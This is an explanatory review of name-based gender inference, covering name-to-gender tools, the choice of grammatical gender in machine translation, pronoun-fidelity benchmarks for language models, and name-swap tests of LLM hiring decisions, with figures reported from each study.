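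Kalhor and Bahrak labelled the names with Genderize.io and Namsor. The two tools gave different labels for 13.16% of the Persian names but only 3.48% of the English ones. Most of the disputed Persian names were rare, archaic or new. Kalhor and Bahrak settled these cases with Iran's official name register, which matched Genderize.io about three times as often as Namsor. In a manual check of 200 names, Genderize.io labelled 95% of the Persian names correctly and Namsor 86%. Both labelled at least 97.5% of the English names correctly.

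Consulting the register only when the tools disagree misses names that both get wrong, because with two possible labels, two wrong answers are always the same. The figures above imply that this happened for roughly 2% to 4% of the Persian names, though a check of 200 names is too small for a precise estimate.

Errors like these can distort comparisons between languages. If a model suggests only men's names for plumbers in both Persian and English, and the tool mislabels 4% of the Persian names but 1% of the English ones, the same bias will seem slightly weaker in Persian because its name list is worse.

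### Names that change gender with place and time

Gautam and colleagues mention that Nicola, like Andrea, changes gender between Italy and Germany. Germany regulates names closely, and parents there could use these two only after a court judgment. Both names also cause trouble in translation, where software may have to choose a gender for the words around them.

Telling a tool the country can introduce errors, because a research database usually records where people work, not where they were named. An Italian man called Andrea at a university in Berlin would get the wrong label because of the country setting. Even nationality helps only a little. When Sebo and colleagues added the runners' nationalities, the share of names with a wrong label or none fell from 8.0% to 7.5% for Genderize.io and hardly changed for Namsor.

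Other naming systems don't fit a list of female and male first names. Gautam and colleagues note that South Indian names often indicate caste. Many Icelandic surnames come from a parent's first name, as in Gunnarsdóttir, "Gunnar's daughter". Such a surname clearly indicates gender, but a tool that reads only first names ignores it. The Chuukese people of Micronesia traditionally give every child a unique name, so a list of existing names would not include a new child's name.

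Gautam and colleagues mention that some Chinese people use a Western name at work. A tool is more likely to recognise a researcher as a woman if she publishes as Lily than if she publishes under a Pinyin name, so the Chinese women it counts may not be typical of those it misses.

A name's association can also change within one country. Leslie is the standard American example, and Coulmont (2014), in *Androgynous names in the USA*, charts its move from boys to girls. Name Census' *leslie meaning and history* gives yearly counts for recent decades:

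| Period of birth | Boys named Leslie | Girls named Leslie | Share of girls |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the 19th century | – | – | Under 10% |
| Around 1950 | – | – | About 50% |
| 2000 | 137 | 3,623 | 96% |
| 2010 | 47 | 1,565 | 97% |
| 2024 | 41 | 495 | 92% |

A list that pools all these births gives a single figure for Leslie, which is wrong for most periods. Few names change this much. FlowingData's *The Most Gender-Switched Names in US History* (2019) counts 2,987 names, about 3% of those in the US data, whose majority gender switched between 1930 and 2018. Some are very common, though, including Ashley.

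The errors also tend to go in one direction. Misa (2022), in *Temporal Analysis and Gender Bias in Computing*, identified 300 American names whose gender association shifted between 1925 and 1975, on balance towards girls. A list without dates will therefore label some men from earlier generations as women. In a history of computing, this would exaggerate the number of women in the early decades and hide some of the later growth in their share.

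Blevins and Mullen (2015), in *Jane, John … Leslie?*, proposed calculating each name's gender association for the time and place under study. Their R package, gender, lets researchers enter a range of birth years and a country. Its guide, CRAN's *Predicting Gender Using Historical Data*, lists Madison, Hillary, Jordan and Monroe as other American names whose gender association has changed. A paper rarely states when its author was born, so researchers often have to guess the birth years. They also need historical records for the right country. Pipal and colleagues tested the package with its US records, and it could label only 3.8% of their Chinese names.

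## Translating a name into a language with grammatical gender

A researcher who counts authors can leave someone called Taylor without a label, but translation software often has no such option. The English sentence "Taylor is an engineer" has two ordinary German translations:

- "Taylor ist Ingenieur", with the masculine noun
- "Taylor ist Ingenieurin", with the feminine noun

Translating "Mary is an engineer" into German involves a choice between "Ingenieur" and "Ingenieurin", and Spanish has the same choice between "ingeniero" and "ingeniera". The English doesn't settle which is right, so software may choose based on the name. Readers of the English sentence will probably assume that Mary is a woman, but "Mary ist Ingenieurin" states that she is. If the software guesses wrong, the translation contains a false statement that wasn't in the original.

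### How often the English leaves the gender open

Translation systems learn from pairs of sentences that mean the same thing in two languages. Saunders and Olsen (2023), in *Gender, names and other mysteries*, looked for pairs in which the English sentence contains a name and its French, German or Spanish translation contains gendered words. They searched film and television subtitles and the proceedings of the European Parliament.

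Their program picks out any capitalised word or series of capitalised words that appears identically in both sentences. This catches nearly every person's name, but also many other words. In samples checked by hand, people's names made up 75% to 81% of the matches in subtitles but only 22% to 41% in the parliamentary text, because so many of the matches there were names of countries and organisations.

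The program then looks for masculine or feminine words grammatically connected to the name in the translation. Finally, annotators read 100 sentence pairs of each kind and judged whether the gendered words plausibly referred to the person named.

| Text and language | Pairs with a name beside a gendered word | Share of these with no "he" or "she" in the English | Share of the pronoun-free pairs where the word refers to the named person |
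|---|---|---|---|
| Subtitles, French | 27.5% | 82% | 29% |
| Subtitles, German | 5.1% | 82% | 32% |
| Subtitles, Spanish | 10.9% | 84% | 20% |
| Parliament, French | 30.2% | 94% | 21% |
| Parliament, German | 19.2% | 92% | 22% |
| Parliament, Spanish | 16.9% | 90% | 29% |

Saunders and Olsen treat the pairs without an English pronoun as ambiguous, and these make up over 80% of every row. A few may contain another cue, such as "mother", which the program didn't filter out. More surprisingly, the last column shows that even when a name stands beside a gendered word, the word usually describes somebody or something else. False matches probably explain part of this in the parliamentary text, but the share is about as low in the subtitles, where most matches are people.

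The share is small, but the German subtitles contain 5.85 million sentence pairs, so the table implies that roughly 79,000 of them have a gendered German word for a named person and no English pronoun to justify the gender.

Pronouns and other gendered words don't always show a named person's gender either. In the subtitle "What if Kreski's still doing what he did when his brother was alive?", "he" could be Kreski or someone mentioned earlier. In "That was your father, Finn", Finn could be the father or the person being addressed. Most translation systems then worked on one sentence at a time, so they couldn't use earlier sentences to resolve the ambiguity.

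### How "John" can trigger a masculine ending

During training, a system predicts each word of a translation and adjusts itself to make the actual word more likely. It has no label showing whom the word describes. If masculine French words often appear when "John" is in the English sentence, the system can learn to produce masculine words whenever "John" appears, even if they describe another person.

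Saunders and Olsen found that masculine words outnumber feminine ones near "John" by 2.2 to 1 in the French subtitles, so nearly a third of the gendered words near this very male name are feminine. But a system that always outputs the most likely word can choose the masculine ending every time. If a woman says "John, I'm tired", the French should be "fatiguée", with a feminine ending, but the name could lead the system to output "fatigué".

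A name can also affect word choices that have nothing to do with grammar. In *Measuring and Mitigating Name Biases in Neural Machine Translation*, Wang, Rubinstein and Cohn (2022) had a commercial system translate "Alice concocted this plan" into Chinese, and it used a word for fabricating. When the name was "James", it used a word for formulating. They found little evidence that such differences favour one gender overall.

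Wang and colleagues suggest linking names to a database that stores each person's pronouns and gendered word forms, but a full name doesn't always identify one person. Saunders and Olsen give the example of the actor Taylor Lautner, whose wife, also called Taylor, now shares his surname. In a sentence about films from the 2010s, the name probably refers to the actor, but translation software often has no information about a sentence's subject area or date.

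### Is "Gloria … Entwickler" a mistake?

Wang and colleagues think software should infer gender from a name when it has no better evidence. They wrote 30 sentences such as "[Name] is the developer of the Sexual Compulsivity Scale", filled in 200 first names and 200 full names, and checked the gender of the noun in the German and French translations. They counted it as an error if a system used "Entwickler" (a male developer) for Gloria.

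They call a name's gender "obvious" if US birth records show more than three times as many babies of one sex as of the other, with a difference of more than 100 babies. More than 75% of the babies given such a name are therefore of one sex. For a name just above that cut-off, a system with a perfect score would still misgender nearly one bearer in four, although most common names are far less mixed.

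These were the results for first names on three commercial services (Google, Bing and Amazon, in an undisclosed order):

| Service | German, men's names | German, women's names | French, men's names | French, women's names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98% | 84% | 98% | 80% |
| B | 99% | 84% | 96% | 89% |
| C | 99% | 58% | 98% | 86% |

The scores for men's names are weak evidence of whether a service recognises them, because software that ignored names and always used the masculine would score 100%. One small research model nearly did this, scoring 100% for men's names and 0% for women's. The scores for women's names are more informative, but are now mainly of historical interest.

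To improve them, Wang and colleagues randomly replaced names in the training text with others of the same gender, so that rare women's names appeared in as many contexts as common ones. Hall Maudslay and colleagues had swapped names *across* genders to weaken their links with other words. Wang and colleagues instead wanted to strengthen the link between a name and its grammatical gender. In one German system, accuracy on women's full names rose from 51% to 79%, while accuracy on men's fell from 96% to 93%. A system trained this way will also use feminine forms more reliably for a man called Mary. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't adequately handle transgender and non-binary people.

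Rescigno, Vanmassenhove and Monti (2026), in *ConGA*, take the opposite view of names in their rules for annotating English–Italian translations. They generally tag a name as ambiguous unless it belongs to a well-known public figure whose gender they can verify, because naming customs differ between cultures and a person's pronouns may not match their name. In a sentence that mentions Lindsay Malloy and Brendan, they tag Brendan as masculine because the sentence refers to him as "him", but tag Lindsay Malloy as ambiguous. Under these rules, a single translation that uses a masculine noun for Gloria is acceptable, and a system counts as biased only if its translations favor one gender overall.

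When the English left a person's gender ambiguous and the Italian specified it, one system used the masculine 215 times and the feminine 35 times in total, and another used the masculine 221 times and the feminine 29 times. These figures cover all ambiguous references to people, including "I" and "you", so they don't isolate the effect of names. Both systems were small or old by 2026 standards.

*FairQE* (2026), a system for judging translations, takes a middle position. Its instructions treat a name as ambiguous only if its gender "cannot be reliably inferred", so whether Gloria counts as ambiguous depends on the language model.

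The sharpest disagreement is over what should happen when a tester replaces "Gloria" with "John". Wang and colleagues want the noun's gender to change. Saunders and Olsen propose a test that would reward a system whose choice of gender doesn't depend on the particular name. They compare inferring gender from a name to assuming that a mechanic is a man because most mechanics are.

### The case for using the name

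That comparison leaves out what happens if the software ignores the name and defaults to the masculine. Suppose that 90 of 100 people with some name are women and ten are men. Writing the feminine for all of them misgenders the ten men, while writing the masculine misgenders the 90 women. For a mostly male name, both policies produce the masculine. Using names therefore mainly helps people with women's names, whom a masculine default misgenders most often.

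Using a name to choose grammatical gender can also help transgender people. A woman who chose the name Gloria so that others would recognise her as a woman does not benefit from software that ignores it.

Saunders and Olsen note that a name usually refers to a particular person, and that readers expect the surrounding words to match that person's gender. German speakers may use a masculine noun for an unspecified engineer, but most readers would take "Gloria ist der Entwickler" for a mistake. The user may have to correct it by hand, and *Gender-Neutral Machine Translation Strategies in Practice* (Dawkins, Nejadgholi and Lo, 2025) cites earlier work showing that this burden falls more heavily on women.

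If the only choice is between the masculine default and the name's usual gender, the usual gender is better for strongly gendered names. It is still a guess and can be wrong for a particular person. This approach also doesn't help with a name like Taylor, or with a Chinese researcher's name that appears only in Pinyin.

### When the software garbles the name

Translation software can use a name as a cue to gender only if it recognises the word as a name. In *A Rose by Any Other Name would not Smell as Sweet*, Sandoval, Zhao and colleagues (2023) put names from New York City birth records into 16 English sentences, translated the sentences into Spanish, Russian, Arabic or Chinese and back into English, and checked whether the same name came out.

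In one example, "Journee is a British poet" was translated into Spanish as "Journee es una poeta británica", with feminine forms, and then back into English as "Girls are a British poet". In another, a Russian sentence greeting someone called Amiyah was translated as "I'm happy to meet you mom".

The three systems preserved 70% to 78% of names on average. The odds of a correct result were 41% lower for names typical of Black girls, and 31% lower for names typical of Hispanic girls, than for names typical of white boys. For example, if a system gets 75% of the white boys' names right, its odds are 3 to 1. Lowering those odds by 41% gives 1.77 to 1, so it would get about 64% of the Black girls' names right. The most common error was a slightly different spelling, such as "Hannah" for "Hanna", so most of the affected names didn't turn into ordinary words.

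This study doesn't test gendered endings, but it suggests that relying on names to choose them would work less well for some women than for others. The study compares groups of names, so it doesn't require assuming any individual's gender.

### What newer language models do

Recent studies have found that systems newer than those of 2022 still default to the masculine. Hackenbuchner, Gkovedarou and Daems (2025), in *GENDEROUS*, had four systems translate sentences such as "The clever assistant finished the work". OpenAI's GPT-4o used the masculine in 80% of the Spanish translations. Across Spanish, German and Greek, it used the masculine more often than Google Translate or DeepL. Oprea (2025), in *GENDER RESOLUTION IN GOOGLE TRANSLATE AND CHATGPT*, found a similar tendency in both products, though ChatGPT offered alternatives more often.

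The sentences in *GENDEROUS* contain no names, so they show what models do by default but not how often "Gloria" would override that default. Newer models are also now available.

Two studies offer some indirect evidence about names. *Beyond Binary Gender Labels* (2024) found that most language models it tested correctly labelled over 80% of male and female names, but under 40% of neutral ones. An and colleagues found that a model's internal representation of a name's gender shifts with the occupation mentioned beside it. A model might therefore treat Taylor as a woman in a sentence about a nurse and as a man in one about a mechanic, which would reintroduce the occupational stereotype through the name.

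A model can produce the correct gender ending without using the right cue. *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (2026) therefore gives credit only if a model correctly translates both sentences of a pair, one with a cue for a woman and one with a cue for a man. Scores were much lower than when each sentence counted separately. Two of the models never used the feminine Italian word for "mechanic", so their correct masculine translations don't show that they used the cue. Training models to follow instructions helped considerably. Paired scoring would also improve Wang's test, because a system that always writes the masculine would score zero.

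### Alternatives to guessing

Translators can also reword the sentence to avoid choosing a gender. In Spanish, they can write "Taylor trabaja en ingeniería" ("Taylor works in engineering"), but not everyone who works in engineering is an engineer. German writers can use "Ingenieur\*in", which is meant to include all genders but is less common and may look out of place in a formal text.

Translation software rarely uses neutral wording when it is needed. Dawkins and colleagues tested 21 systems on sentences whose adjectives usually have neutral synonyms in the target language. Leaving out the person's gender changed the share of neutral translations by no more than three percentage points for any system. Referring to the person as "they" worked better in a few cases. For example, Claude 3.5's share of neutral translations in Icelandic rose from 22% to 40%, mostly because it showed two endings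 at once.

Another option is to give several translations. When Hackenbuchner and colleagues asked GPT-4o for every gender alternative, it produced an average of 3.8 German versions per sentence (89% correct) and 2.6 Spanish versions (93% correct). With this prompt, masculine and feminine versions were about equally common. The output of EuroLLM, a smaller model, included praise for the user's awareness of gender but few usable translations. In the English–French tests of *FairTranslate* (2025), prompting made results worse, leaving two open models with no inclusive translations of occupations and fewer feminine ones.

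Translation software can reasonably show every gendered version of a sentence about one person, but the number of versions grows quickly as more people are mentioned. With two possible forms for each of *n* people, there are 2ⁿ combinations, so a paragraph about five people has 32. Adding a neutral form raises this to 3ⁿ, or 243. Software can avoid listing them all by letting the user choose a form for each person separately.

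The third option is to ask the user which gender to use. Saunders and Olsen suggest adding a gender tag to each training sentence, based on the gendered words in its translation. The system learns to follow the tag, and a user can then set it to masculine or feminine when translating. In principle, the tag could also specify newer, non-binary forms. However, if the software sets the tag based on the name, it is still guessing the person's gender.

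Asking the user works best when they know the person. Someone translating a colleague's biography can set the tag correctly, but someone reading a foreign news story may know nothing about Taylor except the name. A website that translates thousands of reviews automatically has nobody to ask. Storing the answers would save work, but Saunders and Olsen caution that building information about a particular person's gender into a system may be unethical.

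## Tests in which a person's pronouns are stated

Asking the user for a person's gender only helps if the software then follows the answer. Several English-language tests tell a language model which pronouns a person uses and check whether it uses them. If a text gives Mary's pronouns as "he/him" and the model then calls Mary "she", the model has made a mistake, whatever Mary's gender is. Researchers can change only the name and measure how much it affects the model's answer, without having to decide whether "Mary" means a woman.

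### How MISGENDERED works

The best-known test of this kind is *MISGENDERED* (Hossain, Dev and Singh, 2023). Each item gives a person's pronouns and then leaves a blank where one of them belongs, as in "Mary's pronouns are he/him. Mary was very stoic. [blank] rarely showed any emotion."

The test covers 11 sets of pronouns: "he", "she", singular "they" and eight neopronouns, which are newer alternatives such as "xe" and "ze". For each of five grammatical forms, such as "he", "him" and "himself", there are ten sentence templates. The 500 names come from the United States. They include the 100 names most strongly associated with women, the 100 most strongly associated with men, and 300 unisex names. There are also 14 ways of stating the pronouns, depending on how many forms the text lists and whether it uses a full sentence or brackets after the name. Multiplying these together gives

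50 templates × 500 names × 11 pronoun sets × 14 statements = 3.85 million items,

which matches the 3.8 million that Hossain and colleagues report.

The models don't write their own answers. For each item, the test compares all 11 pronouns in the required form and picks the one with the lowest loss:

answer = the pronoun *p* that minimises L(text with *p* in the blank).

The loss L measures how improbable the text is under the model. If "He rarely showed any emotion" has a loss of 2.9 and "She rarely showed any emotion" has a loss of 2.8, the test records "she", even though the difference is small. Random guessing would be right about 9% of the time.

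### The effect of a conflicting name in 2023

Hossain and colleagues tested 19 models, all from 2023 or earlier and very small by today's standards. On average, the models chose correctly 75.9% of the time when the stated pronoun was "he" or "she", 34.2% of the time when it was "they", and 7.7% of the time when it was a neopronoun, which is slightly worse than random guessing.

The results for "he" and "she" depended heavily on the name:

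| Stated pronoun | Women's names | Men's names | Unisex names | All names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She | 91.4% | 44.2% | 81.9% | 76.3% |
| He | 34.7% | 92.1% | 83.3% | 75.4% |
| They | 27.3% | 28.3% | 38.3% | 34.2% |

When the text said that someone with a woman's name used "he", the models were right about 35% of the time, compared with about 83% for unisex names. The average accuracy of 75.9% obscures this gap because 60% of the names are unisex. If the test had used only names that conflict with the stated pronoun, the average accuracy for "he" and "she" would have been about 39%.

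These figures don't show which pronoun the models chose instead, but it was probably the one that usually goes with the name. The wording of the statement mattered much less than the name. Putting the pronouns in brackets rather than in a separate sentence raised accuracy for "he" and "she" from 69.5% to 82.2%.

Names explain little of the failure with "they" and the neopronouns. Even with unisex names, the models used "they" correctly only 38.3% of the time. A more likely cause is that these uses were rare in the training data. One large collection of web text has about 220 times as many documents containing "he" as "xe", and most of the examples of "they" that Hossain and colleagues looked at were plural. Accuracy also varied between models. Of the four versions of Meta's OPT model that Hossain and colleagues tested, the largest used "they" correctly 94.2% of the time, compared with 21.2%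 for the smallest.

Names had some effect on the results for neopronouns. The ten names with the worst results were all women's names, including Katherine and Margaret. The ten with the best results were all unisex, and most were also the names of places or companies, such as Germany, Vegas and Shell. The unisex group is therefore an imperfect baseline, since a model may not treat "Vegas" as a person's name.

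### How newer models do

*Do They Understand Them?* (Tang, Ding and colleagues, August 2025) introduced an updated version called MISGENDERED+. The results below are for prompts with no worked examples, with the 2023 averages for comparison. The neopronoun column is the average of the paper's figures for the eight sets.

| Model | He | She | They | Neopronouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 average | 75.4% | 76.3% | 34.2% | 7.7% |
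| GPT-4o | 96.3% | 95.2% | 98.2% | 96.8% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 90.2% | 94.1% | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 87.3% | 86.4% | 94.2% | 73.9% |
| Qwen-Turbo | 88.8% | 88.8% | 64.4% | 61.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.0% | 15.7% | 24.0% | 30.7% |

The best models of 2025 used a person's stated pronouns almost every time, even pronouns that the 2023 models hardly ever got right. Stronger models have come out since.

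Strangely, DeepSeek did worse with "he" than the much smaller models of 2023. With a few worked examples in the prompt, its score rose to 77.9% for "he" and 99.7% for "they". Tang and colleagues suggest that it may have had less English training data, but it seems more likely that DeepSeek misinterpreted what kind of answer the prompt called for, since a few examples fixed most of the problem.

Claude did worse with "he" than with "they" or most of the neopronouns. One possible reason is that "he" after a woman's name can look like a mistake, while "xe" is probably deliberate. But these results combine all types of names, so they can't show whether conflicting names caused the errors.

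Tang and colleagues did separate the names in another task. They gave the models sentences like "Abigail was very outgoing. She likes swimming", and asked whether the person's gender identity was most likely male, female or non-binary, judging by the pronouns. They counted "male" as correct for "he", "female" for "she" and "non-binary" for any neopronoun.

| Model | "He", man's name | "He", woman's name | "She", woman's name | "She", man's name |
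|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 98.2% | 100% | 98.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 98.5% | 41.7% | 95.5% | 91.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 98.3% | 52.8% | 100% | 81.9% |
| Qwen-Turbo | 96.5% | 75.7% | 90.5% | 63.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 98.8% | 100% | 98.8% |

Names clearly affected the answers of three of the five models when the pronouns were "he" or "she". They also affected DeepSeek's answers with neopronouns, which counted as correct 70.1% of the time for men's names and 99.5% for women's names. This is weaker evidence of misgendering than it looks. The text never states that Abigail uses "he", so a reader of "Abigail was very outgoing. He likes swimming" could reasonably think that "he" is someone else. The figures also don't show whether Claude's other answers were "female" or "non-binary". "Non-binary" would be hard to call wrong, because someone with a woman's name who uses "he" might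 well be non-binary.

Gautam (2026), in *Training in Step-by-Step Formal Reasoning Improves Pronominal Reasoning in Language Models*, used 3,300 items from the original MISGENDERED test to compare six open models with versions trained further, mostly on worked solutions in maths, code and logic. Accuracy rose overall, but Llama 70B's fell. It was the only one of the six that had already been trained to follow instructions, so some of the improvement in the others probably came from learning to do what the prompt asked.

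In one item, the text gave Elijah's pronouns as "ae/aer/aer". In its written reasoning, the model mentioned "he", "she" and "they", noted that Elijah seemed to use something else, and worked out "aer" by analogy with "him". This is one example, and Gautam reports accuracy for all names together, so the study doesn't show whether reasoning makes models less likely to rely on the name.

### When models write their own sentences

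A model that has to choose from 11 pronouns can't repeat the name "Mary" instead, as it could when writing freely. In *Agree to Disagree?*, Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues (2025) examined whether fixed-choice tests predict what models do in free writing. They cut the MISGENDERED items off before the blank and let six open models continue the text. They also converted two other tests so that each had a fixed-choice and a free-writing version.

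The two versions gave conflicting results for 20.2% of items. On MISGENDERED, the correlation between them ranged from about −0.05 to 0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The correlations are low partly because some models got nearly everything right in one version, which leaves little variation to correlate. Still, a model's choice of "he" for Mary in the fixed-choice version is poor evidence that it will call Mary "he" in a story.

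Two of the researchers also read 2,400 of the continuations. They found that models often avoided pronouns by repeating the name or occupation, which registers as a success in an automatic count of wrong pronouns. The automatic count also covered only the first pronoun, so it missed later mistakes and sometimes included a pronoun that referred to somebody else.

Counting pronouns would miss some of the mistakes in the continuations. After a text gave Elizabeth's pronouns as "he/him/his", some models wrote that Elizabeth was a girl. Only the name could have suggested this. Models used words like "girl" unprompted more often in the MISGENDERED items, which use names, than in another test that uses occupations. But the MISGENDERED items also state the person's pronouns, which may itself prompt a model to write about gender, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of names.

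*ProText* (Kotek, Sonnenberg and colleagues, 2026) tested a more ordinary task, having GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrite 640 short texts, such as messages and emails, as journalism or comedy. When the original used "he" or "she", the models misgendered the person less than 5% of the time. When it used "they" or no pronoun, the models often added "he" or "she", usually following stereotypes.

ProText and GKnow differ on what a model should do with a name. ProText counts it as an error if a model adds "she" to a text about Mary that contains no pronouns, while GKnow treats "she" as the correct continuation after "Mary".

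Even so, ProText treats names like words that define gender in one respect. It includes texts about a firefighter who uses "she", but none that pair a strongly gendered name with the opposite pronoun. Kotek and colleagues left out mismatched pronouns for names, titles and family terms because the people writing the texts found them confusing. The low error rate for "he" and "she" therefore doesn't show how models would refer to a man called Mary. ProText's only conflicts between names and pronouns are 30 texts that use "they" for someone with a strongly gendered name.

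### Why a model might ignore a stated pronoun

A model can use the wrong pronoun even when the text contains no names. Gautam, Bingert and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Pronoun Fidelity with English LLMs*, created RUFF, a test that refers to people by occupation. For example, a passage uses "her" for an accountant and later leaves a blank for the accountant's pronoun. Adding one sentence about another person with different pronouns lowered accuracy by an average of 34 percentage points. Two people who did the task each got 99.8% right.

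Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, used RUFF to find out what happens inside ten models when they choose a pronoun. Suppose that a text uses "they" for a technician and then "she" for a customer, and that the next blank refers to the technician. A model could arrive at three different answers:

- "They", if it connects the technician with the pronoun the text used. The study calls this group binding.
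- "She", if it repeats the most recent pronoun.
- "He", if it follows the stereotype about technicians.

To look for these mechanisms, Trinley and colleagues ran a model on two texts, copied part of its internal activity from one run into the other, and checked whether the answer changed as each explanation predicted. They found signs of all three. They then combined the three in a simple formula, which gives each pronoun *a* the score

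score(*a*) = B (if *a* is the technician's pronoun) + Rₐ (if *a* is the most recent pronoun) + Sₐ (if *a* is the stereotyped pronoun).

B, Rₐ and Sₐ are weights fitted separately for each model, and a higher score means a higher predicted probability. The predictions were close to the models' actual probabilities, with a similarity of 0.915 to 0.995 on a scale from 0 to 1. Leaving out B hardly changed this. Leaving out both R and S lowered the similarity to between 0.70 and 0.98, which suggests that most of the models relied mainly on repetition and stereotypes. But for the model at 0.98, B alone did almost as well as all three, so the similarity measure can't always distinguish between the explanations.

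The study used no names, so it can't show how much "Mary" contributes to an error. The name could act like the technician stereotype, pulling the model towards "she" when the text supports "he". But in GKnow, the circuits for names overlapped less with those for stereotyped words than with those for words like "sister", so names and stereotypes may work differently.

The study suggests caution about MISGENDERED. Each MISGENDERED item is about only one person, so the stated pronouns are also the most recent ones. A model could get a high score by repeating them in the right form without connecting them to Mary. A test with two named people who use different pronouns would rule this out, but RUFF and its German counterpart, *GRUFF* (2026), use occupations instead of names.

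### Hiding names from readers and software

All these tests specify the person and require the matching pronoun. In Cao and Daumé's experiment with Wikipedia passages, crowdworkers instead saw the pronoun and had to identify the person it referred to.

Their program could replace names, pronouns and words like "sister", and remove titles. With all these cues hidden, "Rebekah Johnson Bobbitt was the younger sister of Lyndon B. Johnson" became "M. Booth was the younger sibling of T. Schneider", and a later "she" became "they". They hid each kind of cue separately, and also tried hiding all of them and restoring one or two at a time.

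Hiding only the names made the crowdworkers less accurate, but restoring the names made no statistically significant difference when titles and words like "sister" were still missing. The experiment therefore gives no reliable estimate of how much readers rely on names.

Cao and Daumé also gave the altered passages to five programs, all of which predate today's language models. The programs were less accurate than the crowdworkers but mostly showed the same pattern. Their accuracy fell sharply when the passages no longer contained "he" and "she", and one older program from Stanford also did significantly worse with the names hidden.

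Matching names to pronouns by gender usually works, but it fails for people whose pronouns differ from those their names suggest. In "Mary called John before he left", a reader who relies on the names will conclude that John left. If an earlier sentence gave Mary's pronouns as "he/him", "he" could refer to either of them. Software that relies on names to record what each person did would attribute some of Mary's actions to John.

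To test software on more varied text, Cao and Daumé collected 95 documents, including Wikipedia articles about non-binary people, articles from LGBTQ magazines and fan fiction. Some of the people in them change their names or pronouns partway through. The five programs detected at least 95% of the uses of "he" and "she", about 90% of the uses of "they", and only about 13% of the neopronouns. These failures occurred because the programs didn't recognise the words as pronouns, so they aren't evidence about names. *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025) found the same order of difficulty in more recent language models.

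### What a stated pronoun leaves open

Hossain and colleagues warn against treating a stated pronoun as the factual gender that a name doesn't provide, because someone who uses "she" may be non-binary, and someone who uses "xe" may be a woman or a man. Cao and Daumé give the example of men who perform in drag and go by "she" on stage and "he" elsewhere. Other people use more than one set of pronouns, such as "she" and "they", but MISGENDERED gives each person only one set.

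This is a problem for the task in which Tang and colleagues asked for a gender identity. They counted "non-binary" as the only right answer for "xe", and so treated pronouns as proof of a person's gender, much as other researchers have treated names.

A model given the sentence "Mary's pronouns are he/him" should call Mary "he", but that sentence doesn't establish whether Mary is a man. "Mary uses he/him and is a woman" is unusual but not contradictory. MISGENDERED can therefore show whether a model uses the stated pronouns, but not whether it identifies the person's gender correctly.

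## Names in tests of hiring decisions by language models

Unlike a test with stated pronouns, a hiring test usually has no right answer for each item, because nobody can prove that a résumé deserves seven points out of ten. But the résumé should get the same score whether the name at the top is Mary or John. Researchers check this with a name-swap test, which changes only the name in a text and compares a system's outputs. The test doesn't change the model, as name swapping in training text does.

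The design is older than language models. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan tested for racial discrimination by answering job advertisements in Boston and Chicago newspapers with fictitious résumés. They randomly gave each résumé a name that sounded either White or African American. Employers called back 50% more often for résumés with White-sounding names. The random assignment makes it unlikely that résumé quality explains the gap.

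Researchers can run a stricter version of this experiment on language models, because a model can evaluate one résumé under hundreds of names with no record of the earlier ones. An employer who received the same résumé from both Emily and Lakisha would get suspicious.

The applicants are invented, so the researcher can't get a real person's gender wrong. The test only needs to assume that the model associates the name "Mary" with women. If it doesn't, swapping the name for "John" can't show how the model treats women.

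### ChatGPT as a hiring manager

Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, ran the test on 120 real, anonymised résumés from 24 fields, including teaching, construction and aviation. They told each model that it was a hiring manager and asked it one of three questions:

- How qualified is this candidate, on a scale from 1 to 10?
- There are limited places. Do you hire this candidate?
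- You want to offer this candidate the job. What total annual pay do you offer?

They signalled gender in two ways. One experiment used 25 popular names for each gender, such as Emily and Taylor for women and Jacob and Tyler for men. The other used 25 gender-neutral names, such as Jordan, Casey and Leslie, and added "(she/her)", "(he/him)" or "(they/them)" after each. There were also four versions of the instructions: a plain one, one that asked for reasons, one that told the model to uphold the company's values of diversity, equity and inclusion, and one that did both. Together these make

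120 résumés × (50 + 75) names × 3 questions × 4 versions = 180,000 queries per model.

The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Pro, Mistral 7B and three sizes of Llama 2. GPT-4 was given only the pronoun test, to save money. All seven date from 2023 or early 2024, so the results are a poor guide to current systems.

Overall, the models were 14.5% more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé, and they generally rated women as more qualified. But all except GPT-4 and Gemini offered women less money. In the worst case, Mistral offered women in consulting 89 cents for every dollar it offered men. Averaged over all fields, the gap was under three cents. Candidates with "they/them" pronouns tended to get the highest ratings for qualifications, but the models showed no consistent pattern in whether they hired these candidates or what they offered to pay them.

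*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), a study of hiring in Japan, reports that models scored women higher than men in many earlier tests, but suggests that the direction of the bias may depend on the task and the wording of the job description.

Telling the models to be fair didn't reliably help. Gerszberg and colleagues measure bias with a score based on p-values. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the model actually treated both groups alike. The score is roughly

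bias = the average of (1 − p) over all pairs of genders.

They expect an unbiased model to have a p-value near 1, and so a score near zero, but if a model ignored gender, its p-values would be spread about evenly between 0 and 1 and its score would average about 0.5. P-values also shrink as the number of queries grows, even if the difference stays the same size. So the score is a poor measure of how much a prompt reduces bias, though the underlying results give cause for concern. With the gendered names, GPT-3.5's p-value for hiring was 0.012 under the plain instructions. With the diversity statement, it fell to about 3 in a sextillion (a 1 followed by 21 zeros), which is much stronger evidence of unequal treatment.

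### Do names and pronouns lead to the same conclusion?

The two experiments mostly agree on direction. Women did better on hiring and qualifications and worse on pay, whether a name or a pronoun signalled their gender. They agree less on which models treat women and men differently. These are the p-values under the plain instructions:

| Model | Hiring, gendered names | Hiring, pronouns | Pay, gendered names | Pay, pronouns |
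|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0.48 | 0.006 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.012 | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.0004 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.13 | 0.047 | under 0.0001 | under 0.0001 |
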